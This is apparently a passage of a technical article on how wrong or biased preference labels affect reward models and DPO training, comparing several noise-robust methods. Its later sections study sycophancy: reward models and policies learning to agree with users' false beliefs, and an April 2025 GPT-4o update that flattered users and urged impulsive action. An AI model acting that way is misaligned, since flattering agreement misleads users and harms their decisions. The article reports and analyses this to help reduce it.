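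In Liang and colleagues' results, the new loss raised the win rate more than the filtering did, although they call the filtering the most effective part of the method. With Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback data and 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 82.7% for DPO and 86.3% with the new loss. Filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

### Guessing the flip rate

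Robust DPO depends on the developer's guess at ε. If the guess is $e$, the learned probability becomes

$$P = \frac12 + \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2e}\left(p - \frac12\right)$$

A guess of the flip rate that is too low corrects only part of the shrinkage. When the true rate is 20% and $p$ is 0.8, a guess of 10% gives 0.725. A guess of 30% overshoots to 0.95, and a guess of 35% gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability. The loss then has no minimum, and training can widen the margin without limit. The clearest pairs reach this point first, even if the guess is only slightly too high.

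Any wrong guess still leaves the order correct as long as both $e$ and ε are below one half. As $e$ approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the loss becomes unusable. If the true rate is one half, no loss can recover the order, and if it is higher, every method in the table learns the reversed order.

Developers have to tune ε because they can't infer it from a pair's labels. If 68% of the labels favor A, the true preference for A could be 80% with 20% of labels flipped, or 68% with none flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. A policy trained from Llama-2-7B with this setting improved its win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests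 that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

Robust DPO did less well when Liang and colleagues tested it. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, raising the flip rate from 0 to 40% cut DPO's win rate from 90.6% to 82.7% and robust DPO's from 87.0% to 83.2%. Robust DPO lost less, but it started lower and finished only half a point ahead. Label smoothing fell from 76.3% to 58.9%, but this result calls for some caution because the paper prints the smoothing loss with its two weights swapped. This is probably a misprint, since training with the printed formula would teach the policy to prefer the rejected responses.

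Liang and colleagues attribute robust DPO's weak results partly to the difficulty of knowing the exact flip rate. They tuned ε separately for each flip rate, in steps of 0.1, but they added the flips to labels that already contained errors. If a share $b$ of the labels is wrong at random and a researcher flips a random share $f$ of all the labels, the share of wrong labels becomes $b + f - 2bf$. For example, if 15% are wrong at the start, flipping 20% raises the share to 29%.

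### Two 2024 studies that seem to disagree

Shen, Sharma and Qin concluded in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) that random flips hardly affect reward models until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. But Gao, Alon and Metzler warned in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) that a 10-percentage-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by 30 percentage points.

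Comparing the flip rates resolves most of the conflict. Gao and colleagues found that win rate fell by 20 to 30 points only when the flip rate was already above 40%. Below 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Liang and colleagues, among others, repeat the 30-point figure without mentioning the range. The steep drop at high flip rates fits the label requirements above. Going from 10% to 20% flips less than doubles the number of labels needed, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

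The studies also measured different things. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and counted how often the models ranked the chosen response higher, regardless of the margin. The margins did shrink as the flip rate rose, and the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula for $\tilde p$ implies. On UltraFeedback, this made one model's probabilities more accurate, because the model had been overconfident. With 30% of labels flipped, its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

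Gao and colleagues instead trained a policy with DPO, starting from a 770-million-parameter T5 model, and compared its responses with the starting model's on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Smaller margins matter directly here, because they mean the policy has moved less towards better responses. Even with 45% of labels flipped, though, the trained policy beat the starting model more than half the time. It fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

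Calling reward models "unaffected" by random flips is too generous, even for accuracy alone. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models of Shen and colleagues kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Their starting labels differed too. Gao and colleagues had a larger reward model generate all the labels and treated its scores as the truth, so a flip rate of zero meant no errors. The public datasets that Shen and colleagues used already contained an unknown number of wrong labels. In their experiments, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 fastest for Anthropic's dataset and for votes from the comparison site LMArena, and they suspect that Anthropic's dataset had more errors to begin with.

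Gao and colleagues also tried some standard remedies. Neither a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model nor dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, reduced the damage. Keeping only pairs with a large gap between their true scores didn't help against random flips either, because they affect clear pairs as often as close ones. ROPO's filter instead targets labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, as flipped labels tend to do.

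### What later experiments add

In 2026, Luo and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, some with flipped labels, and compared it with a model trained by DPO without added flips. Its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. The win rate fell by about 6 points for every 10 additional points of noise, in line with what Gao and colleagues found in the same range.

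Their own method, which weights each label by its estimated reliability, won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The extra flips can't have helped it, so the small rise is probably due to chance. The method beat a model trained without added flips, which suggests that it also corrects errors already in UltraFeedback, or that the weighting helps for some unrelated reason.

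Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, flipped between 10% and 40% of the 40,000 labels used to train a reward model from Gemma-2B. Their alternative to an ordinary reward model computes the score from a small number of non-negative factors and estimates its own uncertainty. With 40% of labels flipped, it improved on the ordinary model by up to 16.7% and performed about as well as the ordinary model did with 10% to 20% flipped. The ordinary model therefore does considerably worse at 40% than at 10% to 20%.

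Without any added flips, label smoothing changed accuracy on held-out labels by no more than 0.6 points across two models and two dataset sizes. On RewardBench, it lowered the score by 3.4 points in one case and raised it by 0.9 to 2.4 points in the other three. If the original labels contain many random flips, smoothing does little to correct for them.

| Experiment | Trained on flipped labels | Measure | Result |
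|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models, up to 7 billion parameters | Ranking accuracy | 79% to 95% of best accuracy kept at 30% flips |
| Gao and colleagues | T5 policy, DPO | Win rate against the starting model | Under 10 points lost per 10 points of noise below 30%, 20 to 30 points above 40% |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B policy, DPO, Reddit summaries | Win rate against preferred summaries | 63.0% with no added flips, 56.8% at 20%, 49.6% at 40% |
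| Luo and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B policy, DPO | Win rate against DPO without added flips | 45.9% at 10% flips, 34.5% at 30% |

None of these experiments trained a model with more than about 7 billion parameters on flipped labels. Larger models may be better at detecting labels that don't fit, but they can also memorise more of them.

### How far real errors fit the uniform model

Misclicks come closest to random flips, and they are probably a small part of the problem. Gao and colleagues list published error rates for preference labels, including 19% to 37% for human labels on a benchmark called MT-Bench. If those were random flips, annotators would pick the worse response at least 19% of the time even when that response was gibberish. Much of the disagreement must come from pairs that are hard to judge or from annotators who want different things.

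Methods built for random flips can still help when the flip rate varies from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues tested several methods on flips of this kind. DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't use the frozen starting model, deteriorated fastest. Label smoothing, robust DPO and ROPO held up moderately well, although the first two assume that every pair has the same flip rate.

Robust DPO can make shared biases worse, because it amplifies whatever most of the labels favour. In the earlier flattery example, a developer who knew the overall error rate would set ε to 0.2. On the affected pairs, robust DPO would then turn the 80% preference for flattery into 100%.

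## Errors that are more likely on close or difficult pairs

Unlike random flips, pair-dependent errors are more likely on some pairs than on others. Annotators might mislabel a third of the pairs where two long answers differ in one detail, but almost none of the pairs where one response is plainly better.

Such errors can also create a systematic bias, depending on what annotators do when they are unsure. Suppose two summaries of a lease differ mainly in that one gets the notice period wrong. An annotator who doesn't check the lease can only guess. If annotators guess at random, and the mistake is in the longer summary as often as in the shorter one, their guesses don't train a reward model to favor length. But if they choose the longer summary whenever they are unsure, the difficulty of the pair leads to a systematic bias toward length.

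### Close pairs split the labels even without errors

The Bradley-Terry model already predicts disagreement on close pairs. It predicts that 40% of labels will go to the lower-scored response when the true scores differ by 0.4, compared with 5% when they differ by 3. A dissenting label on a close pair is therefore weak evidence of an error.

If 30% of the labels on the close pair are also reversed, the split changes from 60–40 to 54–46. A true difference of 0.16 with no errors would produce the same split, so collecting more labels on this pair couldn't show which explanation is right.

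Labels on related pairs can help show whether errors are more common on close pairs. Suppose response A scores 0.8 above B, and B scores 0.8 above C. Without errors, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 83% of the time. If a quarter of the labels on the two closer pairs are reversed, A beats B and B beats C only about 60% of the time. From those shares, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that A beats C 68% of the time. If the labels showed A beating C 83% of the time instead, that would be a reason to add an error term for close pairs.

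A mismatch between the labels on close pairs and the logistic curve wouldn't prove that annotators made errors, because the curve itself could be wrong. If the error probability depends only on the difference in scores, adding it to the model is mathematically the same as using another curve. Asking the same annotators again, with more time or with the fact they had missed, would give better evidence. If their answers become more one-sided, the original labels contained errors by the annotators' own standard.

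Most datasets have one label per pair, which makes reversed labels harder to identify. If a developer knew the true scores and knew that 20% of labels were reversed at random, a label for the lower-scored response would have an 83% chance of being a reversal when the scores differ by 3, but only 27% when they differ by 0.4. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that, to identify every reversed label from one label per pair, the smallest difference in scores has to grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, that means a difference of about 10, at which only about one label in 20,000 would favor the lower-scored response before any reversals, under the Bradley-Terry model.

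### Reversing labels in a real dataset

To study the effect of wrong labels, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 161,000 training comparisons. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on the altered data. Each model ranked the responses in 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels.

According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average reward margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less when few labels were reversed. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

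| Labels reversed at random | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss a 0.9-point loss. The 4.5-point loss took away about a quarter of DeBERTa's 17-point advantage over guessing.

The general pattern matches what the formula for random flips predicts. But the formula also implies that every margin should have halved by the time 25% of labels are reversed. Gemma's margins had not halved by then, perhaps because they hadn't reached their final size after a single pass through the data.

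Wu also tested how this damage affects best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels graded the selections. That model's own selections scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. Reversing half of the training labels reduced the improvement to effectively zero. Yet every reward model, including those trained on pure noise, gave its selections higher scores as N grew, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have seen steady progress.

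The grading favours the clean reward model because that model is also the grader. The model also inherits any errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels. The experiment therefore measures how much the other models differ from the clean one, and only indirectly how good their picks are.

### Are errors on close pairs really worse?

Wu also reversed every label on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the small-margin labels changed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs and nearly eliminated its average margin. Reversing the large-margin labels changed its preference on 23% and left the average margin largely intact. Gemma showed the same pattern.

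Part of the difference probably comes from choosing pairs by the model's own margin. When the margin is near zero, a small change in it is enough to reverse the model's preference, and this counts the same as any other reversal. Many of these reversals may matter little, since the responses were already nearly equal.

This can't explain why the average margin collapsed, because close pairs contribute little to it. By a rough calculation, errors on clear pairs should even be worse. Suppose a reward model agrees with 55% of labels on the closest 30% of pairs, 66% on the middle 40%, and 80% on the clearest 30%. Its overall agreement is then 67%, about DeBERTa's accuracy. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs lowers this to 64%, but reversing those on the clearest pairs lowers it to 49%.

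Wu argues that close pairs account for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This is true when labels are correct, because a correct label has a weight of about one half in the training update on a close pair and almost zero on a clear one. But a reversed label on a clear pair has a weight of nearly one. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, reversing 5% to 10% of labels, all on very clear pairs, nearly doubled the error in the direction that DPO learned, from 0.078 to 0.150 radians.

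The result may also depend on how the margin was defined. If Wu subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, the smallest margins are negative and belong to pairs where the model scored the rejected response higher. DeBERTa did this on about a third of the test pairs, so nearly all of the lowest 30% would have negative margins. Reversing their labels would make them match the model's scores, which should strengthen its margins. Wu doesn't report which definition the experiment used or which model supplied the margins, and neither definition predicts the result. A repeat should measure closeness independently, for example by how evenly several annotators split.

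Real confusion also reverses fewer labels than Wu's test, which reversed every label in the affected group and so was closer to what an attacker would do. Annotators who can't tell two responses apart guess, so about half of their labels still favour the better response.

### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, replaces the single flip rate of robust DPO with an estimate for each pair. Its loss for one label is

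$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_q)P + \varepsilon_q(1-P)\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label and $\varepsilon_q$ is the estimated chance that the label is reversed. Training has four steps.

1. Train the policy briefly with ordinary DPO, so that its preferences carry some information.
2. For each pair, compute the average and the absolute difference of the responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the policy, and of the scores that the policy implies.
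3. Keep the policy fixed and fit a logistic regression that turns these six numbers into $\varepsilon_q$.
4. Keep the regression fixed and update the policy with the loss above, then return to step 3.

The next table shows how strongly a label affects the margin. A negative number means the label moves the policy towards the opposite preference.

| Estimated flip probability | Force if the policy gives the label 90% | Force if the policy gives the label 10% |
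|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.21 | −0.07 |

Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the noisy labels is also the best one for the correct labels if the flip probabilities are right and none is exactly one half. They also prove that the regression finds the right flip probabilities if the policy's preferences are already right, so each proof relies on the other's conclusion.

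The proof for the regression also excludes near-ties. When $P$ is one half, the loss is the same for every value of $\varepsilon_q$, so the label gives no information about its reliability. FA-DPO has to learn from clearer pairs how errors depend on length and the other features, then apply that relationship to close pairs.

Xu and colleagues injected almost all the errors in their tests. They first removed pairs with nearly equal ratings from UltraFeedback. They then generated a random logistic model on the same kinds of features and reversed every label that the model gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. To make the estimation less perfect, they let FA-DPO use only the length features.

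With 40% of labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 65.0% after DPO. Its win rate against the model before preference training was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO. But a fixed rule for reversing labels is much easier to learn than human confusion. With the smaller Pythia-1B, FA-DPO's accuracy was higher when 30% of labels were reversed (71.0%) than when 10% were (67.2%).

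They also trained Pythia-1B on the full UltraFeedback dataset without added errors. FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO. This doesn't test the method on human mistakes either, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings.

### Leaving part of the data unmatched

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method for finding labels that conflict with those on similar responses. It works on single responses that a rater has marked good or bad, so the equivalent of a close pair is a borderline response. It uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

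1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
2. The reward model predicts a rating for every response.
3. For each recorded rating $r_i$ and each prediction $\hat r_j$, the method computes a matching cost, $C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$. The first part is the squared distance between the two embeddings, and the second is the prediction loss.
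4. A solver finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the data. With κ = 0.8, it leaves a fifth unmatched.
5. The reward model trains on the matched ratings and predictions, and the cycle repeats.

Raters might mark four of five similar answers on how to boil an egg as good and one as bad. If the reward model gives each answer a 90% chance of being good, each "good" rating has a prediction loss of 0.11 and the "bad" rating has a loss of 2.30. At κ = 0.8, the solver leaves out the "bad" rating.

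This method works if similar responses deserve similar ratings and the errors are scattered among correct labels. If raters made the same mistake on all five answers, the wrong ratings would support each other. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern. It also has trouble with borderline responses. When the reward model predicts a 50% chance, either rating has a loss of 0.69, so we can't use the loss to tell which one is wrong.

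Pan and colleagues present SelectiveRM as a remedy for errors that depend on the example. They tested it by reversing labels in three public datasets and training small reward models on frozen embeddings, but they describe the injected errors only by one flip rate for good ratings and another for bad ones, both 20% in the main test. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the best competing methods. Most of the gain came from leaving data out, since a version that ignored similarity between responses still reached 0.065.

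The reward models were also used to train policies to be safer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 with ordinary reward modelling to 0.745 with SelectiveRM. SelectiveRM needs an estimate of the error rate to set κ, and it worked best when κ was close to the true share of correct labels.

### Weighting labels by reliability

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), from Luo and colleagues, uses the FA-DPO loss with a reliability weight $w$ in place of $1-\varepsilon_q$. FA-DPO predicts reliability from features of the pair, whereas RW-DPO bases $w$ on how strongly the policy contradicts the label.

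It also starts with some ordinary DPO training. It then divides each label's margin by a measure of the margins' spread, so that the weights don't drift as all margins grow. A label that the policy agrees with, or contradicts only mildly, keeps a weight of 1. Beyond a cut-off, the weight falls as the contradiction grows. A weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of zero reverses it. The policy then trains with the new weights, and the method alternates between reweighting and training.

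RW-DPO therefore leaves most errors on close pairs alone and works best on clear pairs. In simulations where only labels on very clear pairs were reversed, it flagged 95% of the reversed labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. When labels on somewhat closer pairs could also be reversed, it flagged 70% of the reversed labels.

Luo and colleagues introduced all the errors in their simulations themselves, and in the language-model test they reversed UltraFeedback labels at random. In that test, the policy's margins were a much weaker guide to which labels were wrong. RW-DPO flagged about 31% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the others. When 20% of the labels were reversed, 40% of its flags were correct, twice the rate expected from random flagging. The settings for this test didn't let RW-DPO fully reverse a label, so even the most suspect labels kept a weight of at least 0.54.

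RW-DPO's high win rates may not come from finding the reversed labels. A competing method, PLC-DPO, spread its corrections evenly over correct and reversed labels, yet its average win rate was 54.0%, compared with 54.1% for RW-DPO. RW-DPO also ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO, with 61.2% correct compared with 65.3% when 30% of labels were reversed.

RW-DPO depends on the initial DPO training pointing roughly in the right direction. If the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, the policy can learn that pattern first, and RW-DPO then treats the wrong labels as reliable and the correct ones as suspect. In the simulations with errors linked to an irrelevant feature, none of the methods tested, including RW-DPO, recovered the true direction at a flip rate of 40%.

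## Biases that annotators share

When annotators share a bias, their wrong labels follow a consistent pattern, even if every annotator is careful and would give the same answer again.

### Why more labels don't help

Suppose a user writes that people lose most of their body heat through the head, which is false. One response agrees and the other politely corrects the mistake. If annotators judged only accuracy and clarity, they would choose the correction 60% of the time, which means its true score is 0.41 higher. But they also like responses that agree with the user, which adds 0.81 to the agreeing response's score, so they choose the correction only 40% of the time.

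| Labels on this pair | Typical 95% interval for the correction's share | Chance that the majority picks the agreeing response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19% to 61% | 83% |
| 101 | 30% to 50% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 37% to 43% | Over 99.9% |

The interval still includes the unbiased share of 60% with 21 labels, but firmly excludes it with 1,001. Majority voting also makes matters worse, because it favours the agreeing response more often than a single label does, which is only 60% of the time.

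More generally, let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be the strength of the bias. The log-odds of the recorded labels are then

$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \big[r^*(x,y_1)+b\,f(x,y_1)\big]-\big[r^*(x,y_2)+b\,f(x,y_2)\big]$$

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with scores $r^*+bf$, so a reward model that learns those scores fits the labels perfectly. Random flips make the recorded preferences slightly inconsistent with any set of scores, but a bias of this form doesn't, so no one can detect it from the labels alone.

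The bias reverses only pairs whose true gap is smaller than $b$. Annotators who would choose a correction 90% of the time without the bias still choose it 80% of the time with it. Like a shared taste, strain that affects a whole workforce could push labels in one direction.

### Length and confident tone

A correlation between length and preference doesn't prove that annotators are biased towards length, because longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for, and some people like more detail than others. To isolate a bias, a researcher has to control for the response's other qualities, either by comparing a padded answer with a concise version of the same content or by including those qualities in a regression.

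A reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher doesn't prove that annotators prefer them, because some of that tendency can come from the model or its training. In Wu's experiments, scores followed length most closely when the labels were pure noise.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including assertiveness and truthfulness. A regression on all the features correctly predicted the annotators' choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

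With the other features held constant, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An assertive tone could therefore raise that chance from 50% to about 56% at most. These effects are averages over many kinds of prompt, and they depend on GPT-4 having judged the features correctly.

The effect of tone may also depend on the topic. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, which does not suggest a preference for confidence. But this comparison of averages doesn't control for length, so differences in length could explain part of both results.

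Human labels may have reduced a bias toward eloquence, a related feature. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open-source reward model trained on other datasets with a version also trained on HH-RLHF. They regressed the scores on text features, controlling for the prompt. An eloquent response scored 1.40 points more than an otherwise similar one in the earlier version, and 0.81 points more in the later one. Scores ranged over about 14 points in both versions.

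### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth. In Sharma and colleagues' regression, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response an annotator chose. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, but these two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

A fair audit has to check the user's claim as well as the response, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't an error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) audits three sets of human preferences this way. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, the model's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched human verdicts about 92% and 93% of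 the time.

The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one. The gap is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena is the former name of LMArena.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
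| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Unlike the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, these figures don't control for other qualities of the responses.

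The totals matter less than how the results differ between valid and invalid claims. In HH-RLHF, annotators favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, so much of the overall gap may not be error. Chatbot Arena's voters, however, favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple account that annotators generally reward flattery.

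Correct labels can also teach a reward model to favor agreement with the user. If most users in a dataset are right, the better response usually agrees with them, and the model may learn to score agreement itself highly. It would then reward agreement with users who are wrong, even though every label was correct.

The annotator's role might explain some of the difference between datasets. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when annotators label responses to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. Chatbot Arena works this way, whereas crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if they had written the request. The gap of 23.4 points fits the conjecture, but the overall gap is larger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison can't show whether the conjecture is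 correct.

Annotators can favour a response that repeats a user's mistaken belief even when they have no stake in that belief. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers a correction with an explanation next to a persuasive response that agreed with the user. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Their errors seem to come more from a shared lack of knowledge than from a liking for flattery, but either cause would bias the labels towards agreeing with the user.

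The preference model behind Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgments, did worse. It scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the agreeing response scored higher at most 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95% figure must therefore reflect a preference for detailed answers over brief ones.

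### How training amplifies the bias

Shapira and colleagues derive how a bias in the labels reaches the policy. They assume unlimited labels, so sampling error plays no part in their result. Take a prompt $x$ that contains a false belief, and pair an agreeing response $y_1$ with a correcting response $y_0$. The tilt of the labels is the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{P(y_0\succ y_1)}\right]$$

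The average covers responses the starting model would write. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, the tilt is 0.41. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the tilt equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. When the fit is inexact, a positive tilt still guarantees a higher average score for agreement if it is large enough compared with the model's errors.

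Because the tilt is an average of log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The tilt is then −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average, even though annotators usually choose agreement in most pairs.

Training with the usual objective multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by

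$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\text{ agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\text{ corrects}\big]}$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training amplifies sycophancy when this ratio is above 1. If every agreeing response scores 0.41 more than every correction, the ratio is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the result for a starting model that agrees with the false belief 30% of the time.

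| β | Odds multiplied by | Policy agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% |

A 60–40 preference among annotators can therefore produce a policy that agrees almost every time. These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. They also depend on the starting model. At β = 1, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would rise to only 1.5%.

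When the penalty is strong, the ratio depends mainly on the average scores. As the penalty weakens, the ratio depends more on the highest scores. Suppose all corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −1, and the tenth scores 0.5. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 1 training halves the odds of agreement. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by 15, because the policy concentrates on the agreeing responses that score 0.5. Best-of-N selection can have the same effect when N is large.

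Annotators who favour answers that match the user's beliefs will favour opposite answers for users with opposing beliefs. The reward model can then learn a general rule that agreeing with the user is good, so including users from both sides of every dispute doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for this tilt in public reward models. They took questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an unfounded challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the two groups' average scores. The endorsements scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

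These percentages describe reward models, not human labels. A reward model can score the endorsement higher because annotators preferred it, or because the model can't distinguish true answers from false ones. The percentages also count a slight preference the same as a strong one. Random scoring would favour the endorsements on about half of the prompts, so these reward models did better than chance at rewarding correction.

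### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

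People who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually wrote the prompts themselves, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, but the answer may still have been bad advice. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but users who enjoy agreement also favor it in a test. Testing a reward model on new labels from the same annotators who labeled its training data has the same weakness. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

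The episode is limited evidence about labels because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI offered only an early assessment that the changes had combined to cause the problem, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

### A "systematic" shift that cancels out

In the *Beyond Binary Preferences* experiment, a systematic shift in the labels did little harm, while random labels did a lot. This seems to contradict the points above, but the way the experiment built the shift explains it.

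Each label compared two responses on a seven-point scale, from −3 if the first was much worse to +3 if it was much better. A coin flip decided whether each label chosen for corruption moved one step up or one step down, though no label could move past −3 or +3. The shift could turn a slight preference into a tie, for example by changing +1 to 0, but it couldn't reverse a preference. The upward and downward moves nearly cancelled out over the dataset, and their direction didn't depend on the content of the responses.

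Shifting the labels adds a small random error to how strongly annotators appear to prefer a response, so it isn't a systematic bias as defined here. With every label shifted, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. A random label, by contrast, could be any of the seven grades, so it reversed a clear preference three times in seven.

The paper attributes the robustness to its method, which learns the boundaries between grades. The method may help, but shifts that are equally common in both directions would largely cancel out even without it.

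A constant shift also cancels out if an annotator gives an extra point to both responses, but not if only the longer one gets it. On the seven-point scale, moving every label one step towards the longer response would turn ties into preferences for the longer response, and slight preferences for the shorter response into ties. Moving every label two steps would reverse those slight preferences, but the experiment didn't test either shift.

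### Penalising a known feature

A developer who knows about a bias can subtract it from the reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the response endorses the false belief in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. The right λ is β times the logarithm of the ratio given earlier, or zero if the ratio is below 1. In the example with the 60–40 preference, λ is 0.41 and the policy keeps agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model.

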